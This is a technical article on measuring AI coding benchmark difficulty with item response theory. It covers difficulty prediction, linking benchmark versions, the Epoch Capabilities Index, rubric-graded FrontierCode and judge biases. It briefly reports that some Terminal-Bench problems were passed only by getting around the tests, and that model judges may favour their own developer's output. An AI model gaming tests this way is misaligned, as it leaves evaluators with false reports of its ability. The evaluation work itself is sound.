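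Human experts may judge difficulty better than language models do. In *SciPredict* (2026), language models predicted the outcomes of scientific experiments. They were more accurate on questions that human experts rated as easier, but not on questions that they themselves rated as easier. For code, annotators' time estimates on SWE-bench Verified only roughly separated the problems that all the leading agents solved from those that none solved.

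*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* points out that experts mostly judge what is hard for people. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) shows that this can differ widely from what is hard for models. In logical reasoning, over 90% of the language models solved about a third of the questions that people found hardest. An expert who rates problems for frontier models therefore needs to know how those models tend to behave as well as the subject.

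### Problems harder than any in the training data

When models reach a benchmark's ceiling, its designer wants to predict the difficulty of problems harder than the ones current models solve, but the training data contain little about such problems. Truong and colleagues removed every question on which all respondents had the same result, so their predictor was trained on no question that everyone failed. Keeping such questions helps only a little, because they all get the same fitted difficulty if the same agents attempted them. The regression can then learn how they differ from solved problems, but not which of them are hardest.

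Some problems that no agent has solved are faulty. In the Terminal-Bench 3 record, Lue Chee Lip and colleagues examined 125 problems that no agent had passed honestly and kept only 78 as candidates for real difficulty. Of the rest, 14 had a broken reference solution, eight failed mainly because of infrastructure, four could be passed only by getting around the tests, and 21 lacked evidence that anyone could solve them. A difficulty predictor trained on all 125 would partly learn the features of broken problems.

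Regression also pulls extreme predictions towards the average. If predictions have a correlation of 0.4 with true difficulty, problems two standard deviations harder than average get an average prediction of only 0.4² × 2 = 0.32 standard deviations above the average. Graded features add a hard limit, because a problem can't score above 5 on any scale. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* tries to avoid this with 18 scales that have no upper end in principle, but in practice the top grade is "5+", which covers everything from level 5 upwards. A language model grades how much of each ability or kind of knowledge a question requires, and these grades predicted success on new benchmarks better than embeddings did.

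Ge and colleagues' experiment with GSO comes closest to testing extrapolation. Excluding never-solved problems, GSO's average difficulty was 2.9 logits, compared with 0.4 for SWE-bench Pro and −0.9 for SWE-bench Verified. A predictor trained on the other three benchmarks beat the baseline on GSO by 0.105 (95% interval 0.040 to 0.166), so the features carry some information about how harder problems rank in difficulty.

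AUC can't show whether the predicted difficulties for GSO were too low overall, because subtracting two logits from all of them would leave it unchanged. An error of that size would matter a lot to a benchmark designer. An agent with an ability of 3 has a 52% chance of solving a problem with a difficulty of 2.9, but if the predicted difficulty were 0.9, the estimated chance would be 89%. GSO also involves a different kind of work from fixing bugs, so the experiment tests greater difficulty and an unfamiliar kind of task at the same time.

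The predictor's performance also varies widely between held-out benchmarks. In one version of the analysis in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, the rank correlation averaged 0.28 across these benchmarks with a standard deviation of 0.26, so the predictor was probably no better than guessing on some of them.

A more direct test would be to train a predictor only on the results of older agents, have it rank the problems that none of those agents had solved, and check whether newer agents solved the supposedly easier ones first. The public records of SWE-bench Verified would allow this, since Claude Opus 5 solved some of the problems that every run on the public leaderboard had failed. None of the predictors described here has been tested this way.

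Disagreement between the leading models limits how well a single difficulty estimate per problem can predict their scores. On the roughly 100 problems of *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had a correlation of only 0.42. They differed by at least 40 points on 14 problems, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT on six. At that correlation, no single set of difficulty estimates could correlate above about 0.84 with both models' scores. Current predictors are well below that limit, so better features would still help.

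### Using a rough estimate safely

A designer can use a weak prediction of difficulty to choose which drafts to test first and to give calibration a starting point. The table shows how useful predictions of different quality are, assuming a bell-shaped distribution of difficulties with a standard deviation of 1.5 logits.

| Correlation with true difficulty | Share of the predicted hardest quarter that belongs there | Equivalent number of results |
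|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0 |
| 0.225 (unseen benchmark) | 35% | 0.1 |
| 0.4 (familiar benchmark) | 43% | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 60% | 1.7 |

The last column compares the prediction with results from AI models whose known ability matches the problem's difficulty. At current accuracy, a prediction gives the designer less information than one such result, but it's still attractive when a run takes eight hours. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* estimates that computing the features takes about 40,000 tokens per problem, compared with 100,000 for a single run, and small, cheap models read most of them.

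For calibration, the designer can centre each problem's prior on its predicted difficulty and set the standard deviation to the predictor's typical error on held-out problems. Real results then gradually override the prediction. If every frontier model fails the problem, the prediction still dominates the estimate, so the designer should report a lower limit on the difficulty and leave the predicted value out of any ability score.

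When choosing among draft problems, the designer should also run a random sample of those with low predicted difficulty. Otherwise the hard problems that the predictor missed would never be found. Trial runs with a cheaper model are a good second filter. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) ran Qwen 3.8 27B three times on each candidate and dropped most of the problems it solved every time. The paper warns that this may bias Qwen's own later scores on the benchmark, so the model used for screening should be left out of the final ranking.

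A large gap between predicted and observed difficulty might also mean that a problem is faulty or has leaked. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* illustrates this with two Django problems from OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. The one with missing instructions was harder than predicted, and the one that had leaked was easier. But the predicted difficulty was the same for both, 0.05 standard deviations above average, so the gaps differed only because the agents' results did. Until predictors can distinguish such problems, the gap is little better than the pass rate for choosing which problems to review.

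## Adding harder problems and keeping one scale

Adding harder problems to a saturated benchmark gives scores room to rise again, but the new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. A model that solves 60% of the new set may be better or worse than one that solved 90% of the old set. Psychometricians deal with this by linking, which places results from both sets on one scale using problems or respondents that the sets share.

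### How an overlap fixes the shift

Two separate calibrations produce two scales, each with its own zero. Under Rasch's formula, both scales use the same unit, so the evaluator only has to find the shift between them.

Shared problems are one way to find the shift between the old and new scales. Suppose 20 old problems stay in the new exam, and their average difficulty is −1 in the old calibration and −3 in the new one. Adding 2 to every ability and difficulty in the new calibration puts everything on the old scale.

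Models tested on both sets of problems can also put those sets on one scale. In the table, three models have taken an old set and a new set of 100 problems each. For simplicity, all the problems within a set are equally difficult, so the logarithm of a model's odds of success is its ability minus that difficulty.

| | Old set | New set | Old set, logits | New set, logits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
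| Model A | 80% | 20% | 1.39 | −1.39 | 2.77 |
| Model B | 88% | 31% | 1.99 | −0.80 | 2.79 |
| Model C | 93% | 40% | 2.59 | −0.41 | 2.99 |

The average difference is 2.85, so the new problems are about 2.85 logits harder. If Model D has taken only the new set and scored 70%, it is 0.85 logits above the new problems and 3.70 above the old ones. It would probably have scored about 98% on the old set.

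The standard error of this link is 0.23 logits. It is calculated from the same Fisher information as before, so it grows quickly when the shared models score near the ceiling of one set and the floor of the other. The next table assumes three shared models whose ability is halfway between the difficulties of the two sets.

| New set is harder by | Shared models' scores, old and new | Standard error of the link |
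|---|---|---|
| 2 logits | 73% and 27% | 0.18 |
| 4 logits | 88% and 12% | 0.25 |
| 6 logits | 95% and 5% | 0.38 |
| 8 logits | 98% and 2% | 0.61 |

In the last row, the 95% interval extends 1.2 logits each way. Each shared model also has about a 30% chance of getting a perfect score on the old set or a zero on the new one, in which case it gives no finite estimate of the shift.

The leading models are often a poor choice for linking the old and new problem sets. If the new set is four logits harder, three leaders that score 98% on the old set and 50% on the new one give an error of 0.45 logits, compared with 0.25 for three weaker models that score 88% and 12%. Evaluators have an advantage over school testers because they can run last year's model, unchanged, on this year's problems for as long as its developer offers it. A set of intermediate difficulty would also help, since two links of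 four logits each, made with different models, have a combined error of 0.36 logits, compared with 0.61 for a single link of eight.

More problems cannot eliminate these errors if some models are relatively stronger on one set than the other. If each model's relative strength on the two sets varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, three shared models leave an error of at least 0.29 logits, however many problems they attempt. Estimates of the change in difficulty from Terminal-Bench 3.0 to 4.0 differ between shared models. The new version appears 0.45 logits easier based on Claude Fable 5's scores and 0.13 logits easier based on GPT-5.6 Sol's. Chance could easily produce that difference with so few problems, but an evaluator with only one of the two models could not have seen it.

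Shared problems can also distort the scale if they leak into training data. Suppose five of the 20 problems in the first example leak between the two calibrations and appear three logits easier for the newer models. The average difficulty of the shared problems then falls by 0.75 logits, and the link overstates every newer model's ability by the same amount.

Link errors also accumulate. If each new version adds an independent error of 0.25 logits, a comparison across four such versions has an error of 0.5 logits, not counting uncertainty in the models' own scores.

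### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The largest attempt to link AI benchmarks is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025, set out the method. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

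This is the two-parameter formula, with a percentage score in place of a single pass or fail. The original program fitted the values by minimising the squared errors in the predicted scores, with a mild penalty on large values. To fix the scale, it set the difficulty of the common-sense benchmark WinoGrande to 0 and its slope to 1.

The data included only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about 80% of the table was empty. Linking makes such a table usable because a chain of models in between connects GPT-2 to a current model, even if the two have no informative benchmark in common.

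The index calibrates whole benchmarks, which limits its use for a hard coding exam. It doesn't estimate the difficulty of individual problems, so it can't show which problems to keep or which to run next. A benchmark's slope also means something different from a problem's discrimination, because it depends mainly on how widely the benchmark's problems vary in difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the current scale.

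| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at a capability of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at a capability of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Capability needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 points | about 13 points |

Although a shallow slope is usually a defect in a single problem, it can be useful in a whole benchmark, which then separates models over a wider range of ability and takes longer to saturate.

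The curve also rises to 100%, so it doesn't allow for faulty problems. If a tenth of the problems are impossible, even a perfect model scores only 90%, which puts its estimated ability just 2.2 logits above the benchmark's difficulty.

New benchmarks cause the opposite error. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models had done well on them and most of the scores came from the flat bottom of the curve. A new and very hard coding benchmark would have the same problem at first.

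The single scale also fits coding worst. On SWE-bench Verified, the original fit overpredicted Gemini 2.0 Flash's score and underpredicted Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, while SWE-bench Verified scores alone predicted the horizons worse than a constant guess. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own field. A company choosing a model for programming should therefore give the index less weight than a good coding benchmark.

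### What the Bayesian revision changed at the top

By late 2026 the index had grown to 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. In November, Epoch AI replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

The new program fits capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by MCMC, then rescales every draw so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. A model's index is the average of its draws, and its interval contains the middle 90% of them. Because the rescaling fixes the scores of those two models, they have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

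This matters for the leading models, which are far above both anchors. In Epoch AI's list from late summer 2026, GPT-5.1 is close to the upper anchor and has an interval only 2.3 points wide. Four of the leading models have much wider intervals.

| AI model | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
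| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |

The four models were effectively tied. The best index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a six-point interval equals about five months of progress.

Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is a crude way to compare them, however, because both intervals depend on the same uncertain benchmark difficulties. An error in one benchmark's difficulty tends to move both models' estimates in the same direction and barely change the gap between them. The Bayesian method allows for this by counting the share of draws in which one model is above the other. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The 72% figure corresponds to a lead of only about 0.6 standard errors.

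The revision moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. Its main benefit at the top of the scale is showing clearly which leads are real, but it can't add information that the benchmarks don't contain. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of how Anthropic uses the index, most of the benchmarks were below the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which widened the uncertainty about that model.

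*A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates the effect with a simplified version of the index. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, determines a model's index to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95% determines it only to within 4 points. This fivefold increase in error is based on the assumption that scores are equally noisy everywhere. Epoch AI's new formula assumes less noise near the ceiling, but the error still grows by a factor of about 2.3 between 50% and 95%.

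The noise formula also can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so the program changes such scores to 99.9%. Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice matters. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21 and typical noise of ten percentage points at the middle of the curve, a perfect score recorded as 99.9% fits best with a capability about 21 points above the benchmark's difficulty. If the program recorded it as 99%, the best fit would be about 17 points above. A model's other scores reduce this difference, but four points is most of the five-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2, the leader in November at 174, and GPT-6 Astra at 169.

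Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. This rule guarantees some informative results for each included model, but it will exclude the best models if harder benchmarks aren't released in time.

### A simulation that favours its own formula

When most of the table is empty, simple averages can mislead badly, because a model tested only on easy benchmarks gets a high average. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) measured this effect on simulated data modelled on four fields, by comparing the rankings from simple averages and from the two-parameter formula with the true ranking.

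| Simulated field | Share of table filled | Range of difficulty | Rank correlation, averages | Rank correlation, two-parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language tests | 100% | 1.61 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Drug trials | 65% | 2.50 | 0.922 | 0.996 |
| Self-driving cars | 60% | 2.50 | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Security products | 67% | 3.50 | 0.809 | 1.000 |

When no results were missing, averaging worked just as well. In the security example, averaging moved the third-best product to first because its tests had been easier, and dropped the second-best to fifth. Kang then varied the share of missing results from 0 to 70% and the range of difficulty from 0.5 to 5. The two-parameter formula's average rank correlation never fell below 0.993.

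Those figures are close to a best case. Kang generated the data from the two-parameter formula and then fitted the same formula, so the data met every assumption exactly, with a single ability and no leaks, faulty problems or local dependence. Each cell also contained 200 to 1,000 trials, compared with one to five runs in a typical coding benchmark, so chance had almost no effect. Kang also chose which results were missing so that an average would be misleading, by testing a mediocre system only on easy conditions and an excellent one mainly on hard ones.

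The simulation shows that averaging a sparse table is risky and that linking can correct the resulting errors when its assumptions hold. Kang does not claim that real evaluations follow the formula, and warns that results can be missing in ways that bias the estimates. This is plausible for AI benchmarks, since a developer can choose to publish the scores that make its model look good. The data behind the original Epoch index were also sparser than any Kang tested.

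### More than a pass or a failure

Finer scoring is another way to get headroom, since it can raise the standard on problems that already exist. The graded response model, which Fumiko Samejima published in 1969, extends the two-parameter formula to ordered grades. Each grade k has its own threshold b_k:

P(grade k or higher) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b_k)))

Suppose a coding problem has a discrimination of 1 and two thresholds. Passing the tests has a difficulty of 0, and writing a patch that a maintainer would also accept has a difficulty of 3. An agent with an ability of 3 passes the tests 95% of the time, so recording only whether it passes gives 0.045 units of information. Also recording whether a maintainer would accept the patch raises this to 0.26, almost six times as much.

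Nearly all the gain comes from the harder threshold, which would give 0.25 units by itself. Extra grades near the same difficulty add much less. A problem with thresholds at −1, 0 and 1 gives 0.31 units for an agent with an ability of 0, compared with 0.25 for a single threshold at 0. Even with infinitely fine grades, the figure could not exceed a²/3, or 0.33, which is the information in an exact measurement of the underlying quality. Partial credit is therefore worth at most a third more than a pass-or-fail result on a problem that matches the agent's ability and has the same discrimination. It helps mainly because one of the thresholds is usually close to the agent's level.

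The partial credit model is a Rasch version of the same idea, in which each step from one grade to the next has its own difficulty. An obvious grade for code is the share of unit tests that a patch passes. But one misunderstanding can make a patch fail many tests at once, so ten tests of one patch provide much less evidence than ten separate problems. A patch that passes 19 of 20 tests may also be useless if the test it fails covers the bug it was meant to fix.

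Program speed gives cleaner grades. A benchmark like GSO could record whether a program achieves half of the expert's speedup, 90% of it, or more than the expert did. The evaluator can add the last grade by setting a higher threshold on the same problem, and can raise it again when agents reach it. However, the resulting ability estimate measures skill at optimisation, which may differ from skill at fixing bugs.

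### FrontierCode

Cognition focused on quality in FrontierCode, the production-code benchmark on which Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% in June. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that the benchmark grades patches on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 problems from 36 open-source projects and spent over 40 hours on each problem.

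Each problem has a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch gets the weighted share of the criteria it meets. The checks go well beyond ordinary tests:

- The agent's own tests must fail on the original, broken code, which shows that they detect the bug.
- The patch must stay within limits on which files it changes and how many lines it adds.
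- A language model adapts the reference tests to the agent's function names and error messages, so that a valid solution doesn't fail over wording.
- A language model reviews readability and style against a written criterion.

One C++ problem requires every warning to be printed through a helper function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the helper and the rest straight to the same error stream. The output was identical, so the patch would have passed ordinary tests, but it failed a blocker because a later change to the helper would split the message.

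FrontierCode launched on 8 June with three nested subsets, which show how much the gap between two models depends on the mix of problems.

| Subset | Problems | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 | Gap in points | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended | 150 | 51.8% | 37% | 14.8 | 0.6 |
| Main | 100 | 34.3% | 16% | 18.3 | 1.0 |
| Diamond | 50 | 13.4% | 3.8% | 9.6 | 1.4 |

The gap in percentage points is smallest on Diamond because both models score near the floor there. The gap in logits is largest on Diamond, probably because Extended mixes easy and hard problems, which flattens its curve. The logits are rough because these scores are weighted averages of rubric criteria, not shares of problems solved.

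Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 the next day. Its 29.3% must be for Diamond, the hardest subset, unless it did worse than Opus 4.8 on Main. If it is for Diamond, the best score on that subset more than doubled within a day of publication. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October, less than five months after the original. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the new version, the highest score in its comparison. The rise from 13.4% to 49.1% doesn't measure progress, because the scores are from different versions that no one has linked to a common scale.

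### What a rubric grader adds in error

Tests give the same verdict every time unless the environment is flaky, but a language model judging readability can give different verdicts on the same patch. Any error reduces the information in a result. Suppose the grader wrongly reverses 10% of verdicts, passes and failures alike. On a problem matched to the agent's ability, information falls by 36%, from 0.25 to 0.16. When the agent has a 95% chance of success, it falls by 75%, from 0.048 to 0.012. Grading errors remove a larger share of the information near the ceiling, where finer scoring is supposed to help.

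Systematic errors are worse because averaging over more runs doesn't remove them. Chen and colleagues list three known biases of language-model judges: sensitivity to an answer's length, sensitivity to its position in a comparison, and a preference for their own output. If a judge favours models from its own developer, its criteria are easier for those models to meet than for other models of equal ability.

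An obvious safeguard is to use several judges and keep only the criteria on which they always agree. Chen and colleagues show why this fails. If each of K judges errs independently with probability ε, a criterion survives a test on M systems with probability

[(1 − ε)^K + ε^K]^M

With three judges and an error rate of 5%, this is 21% for ten systems and 5% for 20, so the rule throws out good criteria simply because the leaderboard is long. Chen and colleagues instead estimate how often the judges agree on each criterion and drop those below a threshold. On a benchmark with human verdicts, this raised agreement with people from 0.60 to 0.74 on a standard measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which still leaves considerable disagreement. The study covers finance, medicine, law and general questions, so results for code could differ.

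Lu and colleagues rely more on people. Each author tries to get a passing score with a bad patch, then writes a valid but unusual solution to see if the rubric rejects it. They also write four solutions of different quality to check that the scores spread out. A Cognition researcher reviews every problem. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement on SWE-bench Pro, though they describe it in one place as fewer false passes and in another as fewer grading errors of both kinds.

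### The price of staying ahead

FrontierCode's 150 problems took at least 6,000 hours of expert work at 40 hours each, or about three years for one person. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $600,000, not including the cost of running models.

The Epoch index gives a rough idea of how long such an investment lasts. The table shows how long the best score takes to reach 95% if the frontier advances by 14 points a year.

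| Best score at release | Steep benchmark (slope 0.21) | Shallow benchmark (slope 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.0 years | 5.3 years |
| 20% | 1.5 years | 3.9 years |
| 50% | 1.0 year | 2.6 years |

Most of these figures agree with Epoch AI's observation that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, but they are probably too long for a coding benchmark released now. Claude Fable 5.2's index was 11.5 points above that of Claude Fable 5, which came out five months earlier. That is about twice the old pace. At that pace, every entry in the table would be half as long. Developers also work especially hard on coding, and Terminal-Bench's scores have risen faster than the table suggests.

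Making the problems harder extends a benchmark's useful life less than it seems to. On the steep benchmark, cutting the best initial score from 20% to 5% adds only half a year at the old pace of progress. A benchmark with a wide spread of difficulty lasts longer, but fewer of its problems are close to any one model's level, so it needs more problems to separate the leading models.

### Replacement, open-ended tasks, direct comparison or retirement

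Replacing problems periodically is the simplest way to keep a benchmark hard. Terminal-Bench replaced most of its problems at once, which is expensive and makes the link between versions depend on the few models tested on both. Replacing problems in smaller batches would be cheaper. If FrontierCode's owners replaced 30 of the 150 problems every five months, they would need about 1,200 hours of expert work each time, and the 120 remaining problems would link each version to the next.

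Selection can bias that link because maintainers will tend to keep the problems that models fail, and some of those failures are bad luck. The same problems will look a little easier in the next round, which makes the newer models seem more capable than they are. Rerunning a few older models on the retained problems would show how large this effect is.

Open-ended tasks have no maximum score. An agent can always try to make a program faster or a compressed file smaller, so the evaluator doesn't have to replace the task when every agent succeeds. But improvement eventually approaches a physical or mathematical limit, and the last 1% of speed may take more skill than the first 50%, so someone still has to decide how much credit each gain should get. METR instead extends the range with longer tasks, but these have a maximum length, and people have to estimate how long they take.

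Head-to-head comparison has no fixed ceiling either. A judge sees two models' solutions to the same problem and picks the better one, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns these choices into ratings. Even a problem that both models solve can produce a winner. But showing that a model wins more than half the time takes about 100 comparisons if its true win rate is 60%, and about 400 if it is 55%. The judge may also favor the more attractive code, and the ratings have no fixed reference point unless some older models stay in the pool. Epoch AI leaves benchmarks that use head-to-head comparison out of its index.

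For a coding exam, the best main approach seems to be rolling replacement with a quality threshold, plus a few speed tasks at the top of the scale. This uses automatic tests for whatever they can check and a judge only for the rest. Direct comparison is a reasonable way to break a tie when a company is choosing between two models.

Retiring a benchmark takes almost no effort, and it is right to stop reporting frontier models' scores once nearly all their remaining failures are due to faults in the benchmark. The old problems can still measure smaller and cheaper models that haven't reached the ceiling, and those models' results on both the old and new benchmarks can help put the two on one scale. Epoch AI's index still includes SWE-bench Verified, months after OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it.
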